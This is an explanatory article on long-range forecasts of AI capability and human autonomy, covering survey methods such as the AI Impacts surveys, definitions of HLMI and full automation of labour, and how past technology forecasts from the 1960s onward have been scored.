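# Long-Range Forecasts of AI Capability and Human Autonomy

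## What a long-range AI forecast predicts

A long-range forecast covers events ten or more years ahead. Long-range forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) concern what machines will be able to do, how widely people and firms will use them, and whether people will still direct their own lives and institutions. AI researchers give such forecasts in surveys, economists derive them from growth models, volunteers and bettors post them on prediction platforms, and the heads of AI companies offer their own dates. The dates range from the next few years to the next century, partly because forecasters disagree about the technology and partly because they use the same name for different events.

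### Capability, wide use and social change

The term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most human work, causes most of the confusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, separates three stages that a phrase like "AGI by 2030" can conflate. A capability exists once an AI system has it, most likely inside the company that developed the system. Deployment comes when people and firms use the capability in ordinary products and workflows. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states on a large scale.

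Suppose a computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030, while an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Sarma and colleagues point out that both may be correct. The first forecast is about a system in a laboratory and the second is about payrolls, so no observation in 2030 could prove one right and the other wrong.

The usual precedent for a long gap between the stages is electric power, which factories took decades to turn into higher output. But Sarma and colleagues note that software can reach users almost at once through cloud services, and that sufficiently capable AI systems might help with their own deployment. Some effects could also come before wide use, since a few users could do serious damage with a system that is very good at breaking into computer networks.

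The RAND review should be used with some care. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, drafted most of its prose, and its human authors report that they had to correct wrong citations and confused concepts. At least one confusion remains. The review says that a well-known survey estimate for the "full automation of labour" "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which the survey's wording rules out.

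### HLMI, full automation of labour and AGI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Its main subject was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore any task in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. They were also told, "Think feasibility, not adoption."

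Full automation of labour (FAOL) applies the same test to occupations. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, and FAOL is the point at which this holds for every occupation. The same instruction about feasibility applies, so FAOL depends only on whether someone could build the machines. A world could reach it while most people still went to work.

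Both terms thus belong to the capability stage, and they describe nearly the same event, since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. Yet the respondents gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL only by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Respondents may have considered adoption when answering the question about occupations, despite the instruction, or the wording and order of the questions may have affected their answers. This is the reverse of the example of the computer scientist and the economist, because here one population of experts gave dates decades apart for what looks like a single event.

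AGI has no agreed threshold. The usual meaning, which Sarma and colleagues trace to the founding charter of the AI company OpenAI, is a system that matches or beats people at most economically valuable work. That is a much lower bar than HLMI, which covers every task, so AGI could arrive years earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues, in a 2025 paper that the RAND review summarises, instead compare AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. On their scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 percent and its successor GPT-5 scored 57 percent. "Transformative AI", another common target, means AI that changes the economy or society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so it belongs to the stage of social change. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model that predicts when a narrower target, the "Automated Coder", will arrive. AI reaches this target when the leading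 AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding, which could happen before any machine is able to do physical work such as wiring a house.

Surveys have defined HLMI in different ways. An earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom defined it as machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The RAND review quotes that easier definition when it discusses the gap between 2047 and 2116, although Grace and colleagues asked about every task. To interpret a date for HLMI or AGI, a reader needs to know what question the forecasters were asked.

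The AI of late 2026 falls short of HLMI, though it is improving quickly. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new leading models within ten days in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Such models are also becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the testing organisation METR. Progress is fastest on work that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. Results are weaker on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it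 had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that AI handles far shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks imply.

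### Median years and conditional forecasts

A forecaster who is unsure when an event will happen can spread probability over many years. The simplest way to read the resulting distribution is to look at the total probability that the event happens by a given year. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the probability of HLMI was 10 percent by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047. The year at which the probability reaches 50 percent is called the median year. A median of 2047 leaves an even chance that HLMI arrives later or never, so it is not a prediction that HLMI will arrive in 2047.

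The median also doesn't show how wide the distribution is. Two forecasters could both give 2047 as their median year, while one puts 10 percent on arrival by 2040 and 90 percent by 2055, and the other puts 10 percent by 2028 and 90 percent only by 2120. Someone planning for the 2030s would get very different advice from them.

To combine many forecasts, Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each set of three points, and averaged the curves. The median of the averaged curve can differ from the typical respondent's view. If three people give 60, 55 and 5 percent for arrival by 2045, two of them have a median year before 2045, but the average is 40 percent, so the group's median falls after 2045. Every gamma curve also climbs towards 100 percent, so the method cannot represent a respondent's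 belief that the event may never happen.

The far end of the curve deserves particular caution. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so their last date was usually around 2073. Their probabilities for later years, and so their contribution to the 2116 median for FAOL, come entirely from the shape of the fitted curve. The other half gave a year for each of three fixed probabilities and could choose any year, however distant.

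Few forecasts reach 2100 in any form. Sarma and colleagues gather recent central estimates from surveys, prediction platforms and models of computing power. Most fall between 2030 and 2050, and the FAOL median is a rare exception. We also can't infer from a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047 how people will live in 2080, whether or not HLMI exists by then.

Many forecasts also carry a condition. Grace and colleagues asked about HLMI on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and attached no such assumption to FAOL. Their 50 percent by 2047 is thus a conditional forecast: it holds for the futures in which no war, disaster or similar event interrupts science. To obtain an unconditional figure, one needs to weigh both kinds of future:

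P(HLMI) = P(HLMI, given no disruption) × P(no disruption) + P(HLMI, given disruption) × P(disruption)

A forecaster might accept the survey's 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047 if there is no major disruption. If, for illustration, the same forecaster sees a 20 percent chance of a major disruption and only a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2047 in that case, the unconditional forecast is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.42, or 42 percent. Quoting the survey without its condition would overstate this forecaster's estimate.

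Attaching conditions to a forecast causes problems, but it is also useful. As Sarma and colleagues observe, an official who knows only that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening can learn little from that about whether a given policy would change the chance. The official could learn this by comparing two conditional forecasts, one with the policy and one without it.

### What human autonomy means

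*Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2023) defines human autonomy as a person's "effective capacity for self-governance". Engineers use the word differently, calling a machine autonomous when it works without supervision. Human autonomy in Prunkl's sense has two dimensions, authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs, values and reasons are her own and not the result of manipulation or distortion. A voter deceived by a targeted campaign loses authenticity, even though he can still vote however he likes. Agency means that a person can act on her beliefs, values and reasons and has meaningful options. If a biased algorithm shuts a patient out of treatment, she loses agency even though her judgment is sound.

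Forecasts about AI need to distinguish three kinds of human agency that they tend to mix up: people's control over particular decisions, their skill to decide unaided, and their collective power over institutions. Suppose a woman lets an AI system manage her savings. She keeps control because she can overrule any trade, but after ten years she may have lost the skill to judge one without help. If three companies' systems come to manage most of a country's savings, the public may also lose much of its power over the financial system, even though each saver can still overrule any trade.

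People can also lose control over decisions about matters they understand. A loan applicant, for example, may understand his finances very well and have no say when an automated system turns him down.

Prunkl lists loss of competence as a threat to agency, which may happen when people routinely hand decisions to AI systems. Her definition of autonomy covers individuals, not collective power, though she calls autonomy a prerequisite of liberal democracy. Authenticity matters to all three parts, because control over a decision is worth little to people if someone else has planted their aims.

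Expert studies do not always separate different kinds of autonomy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study (repeated rounds of questions to a panel of experts) with 272 participants. One item on its list of risks is "Loss of human agency and autonomy". The description covers delegating key decisions to AI, feeling disempowered, losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life, and becoming "cognitively enfeebled". In their comments, experts described different dangers. One imagined people delegating so much to the tools of two companies that they stop thinking critically, while the companies' owners gain influence. Another expected society to lose track of millions of interacting AI agents. Readers can therefore tell from a high rating for the item that experts are worried, but not which kind of autonomy they expect people to lose.

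A forecast about autonomy is also hard to check unless the forecaster says in advance what would count as a rise or a fall. On one influential account, which Prunkl takes from the philosopher John Christman, a decision is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after critical reflection. Researchers cannot establish this just by watching what people do. Someone who accepts every suggestion from an AI assistant may have been misled, or may have thought carefully and found the suggestions good. To find out, a researcher would have to give her a chance to reflect and then ask whether she feels alienated from her decisions.

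### A chain of assumptions

Claims about AI and autonomy usually depend on all three stages, and each stage adds uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance that a certain capability will exist by 2050, a 60 percent chance that it will be in wide use by then if it exists, and a 50 percent chance that people will have more autonomy than they have now if it is in wide use. Although each step is at least 50 percent likely, the chance that all three happen is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24, or 24 percent.

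The figures can be multiplied because each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Wide use requires the capability, so its overall chance in this example is 48 percent. Multiplying 80 percent by 48 percent and then by 50 percent would count the first step twice and give 19 percent.

The 24 percent is also lower than the forecaster's overall probability that autonomy will rise, because other things could raise it, such as better schools, legal reform, higher incomes or much simpler software. Suppose she gives these other routes a 25 percent chance of success, whichever step in the chain fails.

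| Situation in 2050 | Chance of the situation | Chance of more autonomy in it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability exists and is in wide use | 48% | 50% | 24% |
| Capability exists without wide use | 32% | 25% | 8% |
| Capability does not exist | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| All situations | 100% | | 37% |

Her total is 37 percent. The other 63 percent includes every future in which autonomy stays about the same, so it is not a forecast of less autonomy.

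These figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic, and no one could defend them without first defining "more autonomy." The 50 percent might be reasonable if autonomy means control over particular decisions and the capability is a good assistant that follows instructions. The same forecaster could well choose a much lower number for the skill to decide unaided, since people who use an assistant for everything get little practice in managing without one.

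## How past long-range technology forecasts turned out

No real forecaster gave the probabilities in that table. To find out whether people can give good probabilities for events decades away, we can look at old forecasts whose dates have passed.

### Forecasts from the 1960s

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) predicted that people and computers would soon think together. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work. When Licklider logged his own working hours in 1957, he found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on preparation, such as looking things up and plotting graphs. He thought a machine could do most of that better.

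An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not be able to do much thinking of military significance until 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop the partnership between people and computers and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". Within 10 to 15 years, he imagined "thinking centers" that would combine the functions of a library and a computer and be wired to one another and to their users.

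"Man-Computer Symbiosis", J.C.R. Licklider's 1960 paper, got the general picture right. Computer networks grew from the late 1960s, and people now do much of their thinking at a computer. Licklider was wrong that nobody would store whole scientific papers in computer memory. His most important date can hardly be wrong, because he expected the partnership between people and computers to last 10 to 500 years from 1965, which means it could end at any time between 1975 and 2465. He was just as vague about human control, writing that people would set the goals "at least in the early years" without saying when those years would end.

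Herbert Simon made a much riskier prediction in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), where he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. That is close to the modern definition of HLMI. No such machine existed in 1985, and none exists in late 2026. Simon had helped to write the General Problem Solver, one of the programs that Licklider cited as evidence of progress. The AI researcher Karpathy (2023) observes in *Licklider 1960* that the work of those years must have felt like rapid progress.

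RAND tried to replace individual guesses with a procedure. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, used the Delphi method, which RAND researchers had been developing since the late 1940s. The organisers send a panel of experts a questionnaire about, for example, when an invention will come into use. The experts answer separately, without knowing who else is on the panel. The organisers then send everyone a summary of the answers, with the reasons behind the most extreme ones, and invite them to answer again. After a few rounds the answers usually converge, though sometimes they cluster around two dates.

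Helmer (1967) wrote in *Analysis of the Future* that a new attitude to the future in the 1960s had already led planners to replace "haphazard intuitive gambles" with careful analysis. The Delphi method keeps experts anonymous, which stops a senior or forceful expert from swaying the others and lets people change their minds without losing face. But experts can still converge on a wrong answer, either because they share a mistake or because they don't want to stand out. Daye (2018), who worked through RAND's archives, found that the method's inventors kept changing its design between 1948 and 1968.

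Some forecasts from 1964 included date ranges but described outcomes too vaguely to score easily. One was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed such forecasts in 2019 for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, points out that whether this came true on time depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. The internet reached those numbers of users in different decades. Another forecast was that "reliable weather forecasts" would arrive between 1972 and 1988, but it included no measure of reliability.

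The best-known work of the period was *The Year 2000* (1967) by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Kahn had worked on nuclear strategy at RAND before he co-founded the Hudson Institute, where he studied the long-term future. The book lists 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century".

### How Kahn and Wiener did

Richard Albright scored the list in 2002. He asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each forecast independently on a five-point scale, where 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good prediction that had come true, 3 "not yet", 4 wrong, and 5 absurd. He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 forecasts met that standard.

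This rule is fairly strict. If seven judges gave a forecast a 2 and one gave it a 3, the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed. An innovation that arrived in 2005 would also count as a miss, although being off by five years over a 38-year span would be very good for many purposes.

Albright found that about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, against less than half in other fields. He suggested that forecasters did better on computing because it already had a long record of falling costs and rising performance in 1967, which gave them a trend to extend. The four best-rated forecasts were cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and many uses for lasers. The four worst-rated were human hibernation for months or years, human hibernation for hours or days, nuclear explosives for mining and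 power, and cheap ground-based missile defence.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, examined how confident Kahn and Wiener had been in their forecasts. He did not score the list again because he thought Albright's method was reasonable enough. Kahn and Wiener wrote that a responsible person could argue for the "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree with about 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. If they meant that 90 to 95 of the innovations would arrive, they expected about twice as many as actually did.

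On a milder reading, Kahn and Wiener thought most of the items had a good chance, perhaps 65 to 90 percent each. Muehlhauser rejects this reading because the book next lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between one to five and five to one correspond to probabilities between 17 and 83 percent, so anything more likely than every item on that list must have a probability above 83 percent. Even on the milder reading, they were overconfident, since 90 innovations with a 65 percent chance each would produce about 59 successes.

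Kahn and Wiener might have objected to this evaluation. They wrote that their book was not an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, and most of it consists of projections they did not call likely. Muehlhauser accepts this objection for the broad scenarios, but not for a list of inventions that Kahn and Wiener described as very likely.

### Hit rates in other studies

Kott and Perconti (2018) reported much higher figures in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. The two US Army Research Laboratory researchers collected 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from five works published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists judged the forecasts in their own fields. A forecast counted as fully true if anyone in a technologically developed country had built and qualified the system, offered it for sale, or put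 it into use, even experimentally. Judges could also give partial credit. When they disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view rather than an average, giving extra weight to the most knowledgeable judges.

The mean score was 0.76 out of 1. Kott and Perconti, like Albright, found a large gap between fields. The 38 forecasts about sensing, communication, command and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Forecasts about sensing scored 0.95, and those about weapons that fire at visible targets scored 0.50. If a score of at least 0.5 counts as a success, 36 of the 38 forecasts in the first group succeeded, as did 30 of the 43 in the second. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

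There are several reasons to discount the 0.76. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to judge, and they removed caveats, so that "X may be possible if research succeeds" became "X will be available". Without the caveats, we can't tell whether the forecasters were overconfident. Some of the forecasts also contradict each other. One was that an aircraft will carry a laser able to destroy other aircraft, and another was that laser weapons will not be available on ground or air platforms. Kott and Perconti also didn't count technologies that arrived but nobody had predicted, which they describe as an equally serious failure.

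They tested forecasts of capability rather than deployment because armies often leave a working technology unused until a war requires it, and they wanted to separate technological progress from politics. The 0.76 therefore does not measure how well people foresee a technology's spread or its effects on society.

In a 2013 study that Kott and Perconti summarise, Fye and colleagues found that only 14 percent of technology forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded, against 38 to 39 percent of shorter ones. The way they scored forecasts explains part of the difference. A forecast succeeded only if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. If someone predicted in 1980 that a technology would arrive in 2000, it had to arrive between 1994 and 2006. An arrival in 1990 would count as a failure under this rule but a success under Kott and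 Perconti's.

Parente and Anderson-Parente scored a smaller exercise, which Kott and Perconti also describe. In 1981 a panel predicted that nine developments in mental health care would occur by 2011 and that nine others would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions (72 percent) were right. If the developments were independent, someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty. The developments probably weren't independent, so the result is weaker evidence of skill than it looks.

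### Judgments over 5, 10 and 25 years

None of these studies can measure calibration properly, because the forecasters rarely gave numerical probabilities. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did collect such probabilities, from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. He and his colleagues scored them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski et al., 2024). Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would declare and test nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance of border changes and secessions. The researchers counted people as experts if the subject was a substantial part of their professional work.

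They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

That score is easy to beat because most countries never build a nuclear bomb, so Tetlock and colleagues also compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One always predicts no change. The other assigns every country a probability of change equal to the actual frequency for the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

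| Subject and period | No change | Actual frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

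Forecasts were less accurate over longer periods, but at 25 years the forecasters still beat both rules. The experts did clearly better than the non-experts on nuclear weapons. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72 percent to countries that acquired declared weapons and 9 percent to those that did not, while the non-experts gave 52 and 13 percent. When the experts put a probability above 50 percent on an event, it failed to happen 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for non-experts, so the experts were not simply raising more alarms.

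On borders, expertise made no difference. Both groups also underestimated how often borders would change.

This is the best evidence in the record that people can make useful probability judgments 25 years ahead, but it is thin. Only three countries on the list changed their nuclear status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance of succeeding, and they say that they asked easy questions in a placid period. The forecasters worked fast, at about one country a minute, on a scale that had no value between 0 and 10 percent. As a result, 65 percent of their answers were zero.

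The study also exposed a common mistake about long periods. If an event has the same chance *f* of happening in each period, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once in *T* periods is:

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

If an event has a 10 percent chance of happening in each five-year period, the chance that it happens at least once is 41 percent over 25 years and 88 percent over a century. Most forecasters who gave at least 10 percent for the first five years raised their later estimates by less than a constant rate implies. They may have stayed too close to their first number, or they may have expected the risk to fall over time. Anyone who turns a view of the next decade into a forecast for 2100 faces the same problem on a larger scale.

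### Why the record is hard to learn from

In 2019, Muehlhauser examined how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be and concluded that he could learn little from past forecasting exercises. He found that the studies by Albright, Fye and colleagues, Kott and Perconti, and Parente and Anderson-Parente shared many of the same weaknesses. He also paid the Fye team for a follow-up study of long-range forecasts, but advised readers not to draw major conclusions from it.

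Vague wording is the most obvious problem. A 1964 forecast said that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it did well only on IQ tests, or if it beat people at chess. Chess programs beat the best human players before 2000, so one reader could judge the forecast a success and another an obvious failure.

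Some past forecasts were precise. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. A 1980 forecast put the world population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and it was about 6.1 billion. Both were too high but close enough to be useful, and both concerned quantities that change slowly and have an agreed method of measurement. A precise forecast can still be hard to check. For a forecast that the United States would have 232 million people aged 14 and over, researchers found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which had figures only for people aged 15 and over.

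Missing confidence levels hinder the evaluation of forecasts as much as vague wording does. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if she gave each a 50 percent chance, but badly overconfident if she gave each 90 percent. Most old forecasters gave no numbers. Some wrote "likely" or "possibly", which different readers take to mean very different probabilities.

A hit rate also means little without a baseline, because anyone can score 100 percent by predicting only easy things. To tell whether Kahn and Wiener had special skill, we would need to compare their forecasts with what other informed people expected in 1967, or with a simple extension of existing trends, but nobody collected those forecasts at the time. Tetlock's simple rules are useful because they provide such a baseline.

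Muehlhauser doubts that the forecasters had much reason to try hard. Most exercises had no plan to check the results, and as far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent ones ever checked. Few exercises had several people or methods compete to answer the same questions. The studies also lacked random assignment, so they couldn't show why one method did better than another. The questions often differed from those that a foundation, or anyone else, needs to answer today.

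He concludes that the reliability of long-range forecasts is unclear. The record doesn't justify much trust in them, but it doesn't show that they are worthless either. He kept making them in his own work, with numerical probabilities so that someone could score them later.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the same foundation, judged the record more favourably in a 2022 essay. He drew on a review the consultancy Arb Research did for him, which scored predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov and Clarke did respectably and Heinlein did badly. Karnofsky concluded that the record of past futurists looks fine, meaning it gives no reason to think long-range forecasting is hopeless.

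This is compatible with most of what Muehlhauser found. Karnofsky was answering people who say that such forecasts always fail, and a few good forecasts are enough to refute that claim. Showing that a particular forecaster deserves trust takes much more evidence. The three writers rarely gave probabilities, and a scorer has to interpret any loosely worded predictions, so their forecasts are hard to score for the same reasons as Kahn and Wiener's.

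### Predictions of human-level AI

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of them gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. If people in 1970 and people in 2010 both expect AI in about twenty years, the number may have more to do with the forecasters than with the technology. Twenty years is soon enough to attract interest and far enough away that few people will remember the prediction.

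Sarma and colleagues quote Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". The research group AI Impacts later traced the claim about experts to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

The predictions do cluster 15 to 25 years ahead, but the dataset can't support strong claims about why. It consists of public statements that the compilers happened to find, and people who expect AI soon have more reason to make such statements than people who expect it in 200 years. The predictions use different definitions of AI, and many had to be reduced to a single year. Almost two thirds of them also fall outside the 15-to-25-year range. The study gives a reason to be wary of any lone prediction that AI is twenty years away. It can't show that a survey or model with a similar date is wrong, since a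 repeated forecast of twenty years will eventually be right.

### Arguments that long-range forecasting cannot work

Some critics think that better record-keeping would not help. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that we cannot predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and we cannot predict by rational methods how our knowledge will grow. The second premise rests on logic. If we could say today exactly what scientists will discover in 2060, we would already have made the discovery.

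The best reply is that a forecaster can predict that people will cross a threshold without knowing how they will do it. Kahn and Wiener predicted cheap, high-capacity communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". They could do so without knowing which technology would contribute most, because engineers were pursuing several routes and the cost of communication was already falling. Albright's judges rated the prediction among the four best on the list. Someone can likewise give a probability that machines will match human workers by 2060 without being able to design such a machine.

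The reply to Popper works best when the thing being forecast follows a trend, or when several routes lead to the same result. Human hibernation had neither, and the discoveries it needed never came. Popper's argument also remains strong against detailed pictures of society in the distant future, which depend on inventions nobody has imagined. But he was arguing against philosophers who claimed to know the laws of history, and a forecaster who offers a probability claims much less than they did.

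Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict, an effect called reflexivity. Sarma and colleagues observe that optimistic AI forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up the work, while pessimistic ones may slow it down. If experts forecast that people will lose control of important institutions, the forecast may turn out to be wrong because governments responded with laws that prevented it.

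Moore's law shows that a forecast can become more accurate because people act on it. Gordon Moore noticed in the 1960s that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate. Chip companies came to treat the trend as a schedule, and industry planners based their technology roadmaps on it. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company believed it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace.

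A forecaster can also allow for how people will react to the forecast. Suppose an accident has a 60 percent chance of happening if nobody forecasts it, and each 10 percentage points of forecast probability lead people to take precautions that cut the chance by 4 points. If someone publishes a forecast *p*, the chance becomes 0.6 − 0.4*p*. A forecast of 60 percent would then be too high, because the chance would fall to 36 percent, but a forecast of 43 percent would be accurate. Herbert Simon showed in 1954, for election forecasts, that a forecast that stays accurate after publication always exists as long as people's response changes smoothly with the forecast.

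In practice nobody knows the response that precisely, but forecasters can roughly allow for it, and some of Tetlock's did. In 1997 one of them explained that the Middle East was hard to predict because several countries there had the means to build a bomb, but Israel and the United States were watching and would make building one difficult. Conditional forecasts avoid part of the problem because they take the response as given.

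The hardest objection to answer about forecasts for 2100 is that no trend stays stable for a century. Kahn and Wiener accepted much of this. They thought at least one turning point was likely over any period of decades, and that even their most probable projection might have less than one chance in a hundred of coming true. Sceptics such as Nassim Taleb go further and argue that distant forecasting is impossible, because tiny differences in starting conditions can change the course of history in complex societies.

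Tetlock and colleagues reply that predictability declines at different rates for different things. Their forecasters' errors grew about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons. They add that someone who gives past evidence no weight must be certain that a break with the past is coming, which is itself a bold forecast. A cautious forecaster can allow for breaks in trends by spreading the probability over more years.

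It is unclear how far into the future this reply holds. Albright's scoring covered 33 years, the longest period in any of these studies. Tetlock and colleagues projected their accuracy curves beyond 25 years. On that projection, the nuclear forecasters should still do better at 100 years than someone who always answers 50 percent, while the border forecasters would fall to that level just after 50 years. But extending the curves assumes the stability that the sceptics deny. Always answering 50 percent is also a very weak baseline for such questions, since predicting no change beat it in every row of the table.

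The 1997 group made one forecast for a full century, on the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the first 25 years, the proliferation experts gave an average of 11 percent and the others 18 percent. No such attack took place, so the experts scored better. For the whole hundred years, the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40 and 42 percent. Nobody can score those forecasts until 2097 unless such an attack happens sooner.

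## Surveys of AI researchers on when machines will match human workers

Surveys of AI researchers improve on the forecasts of the 1960s because the respondents all give numerical probabilities for an event with a written definition. Nobody can score their main forecasts yet, so we have to judge the surveys by how the organisers chose the respondents, worded the questions and combined the answers.

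The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the best-known early survey in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people: participants at two conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. The 170 who replied gave a median year of 2040 for high-level machine intelligence, under the survey's easier definition. One of the conferences was about AGI, and its participants probably came because they took the idea seriously. Their median was 2040, compared with 2050 for the most-cited authors.

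### How the AI Impacts surveys work

The research group AI Impacts has run four larger surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the group kept almost all the questions the same through the first three rounds so that readers could compare the answers over time.

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 in any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. In a pilot, they offered some researchers $50 and others nothing. Those offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered $50 to everyone. 2,778 people responded, 15 percent of those with working addresses.

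To keep the survey short, Grace and colleagues gave most questions to a random subset of respondents. They received usable answers from 1,714 people about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and from 774 about full automation of labour (FAOL). They also randomly assigned respondents to one of two versions of the timing questions. Respondents estimated either the number of years until a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance (fixed-probability) or the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years (fixed-year). For HLMI, the longest fixed-year period was 40 years instead of 50 because the organisers kept a mistake from an earlier round for consistency.

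Grace and colleagues removed answers in which the probability fell over time, and replaced "never" with 100 million years. They then fitted a gamma curve to each person's three points by making this sum as small as possible:

(*p*₁ − *q*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *q*₂)² + (*p*₃ − *q*₃)²

Each *p* is a probability from the respondent, and each *q* is the height of the curve at the same date. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found some very poor fits. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent, which cut the chance of a later date from one in ten to one in 5,000. But when he refitted the data with curves that pass through every point, the combined forecast hardly changed.

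Averaging the years instead of the curves would not work, because a few enormous answers would dominate the mean. In the fixed-probability version, the mean answer for a 50 percent chance of full automation of labor was about 784,000 years.

### Results from four rounds

| Round | 50 percent year for HLMI | 50 percent year for FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
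| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The years for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio. Portfolio gives 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 round, the figure AI Impacts first published. Grace and colleagues later made small changes to their code and data cleaning, which moved it to 2060.

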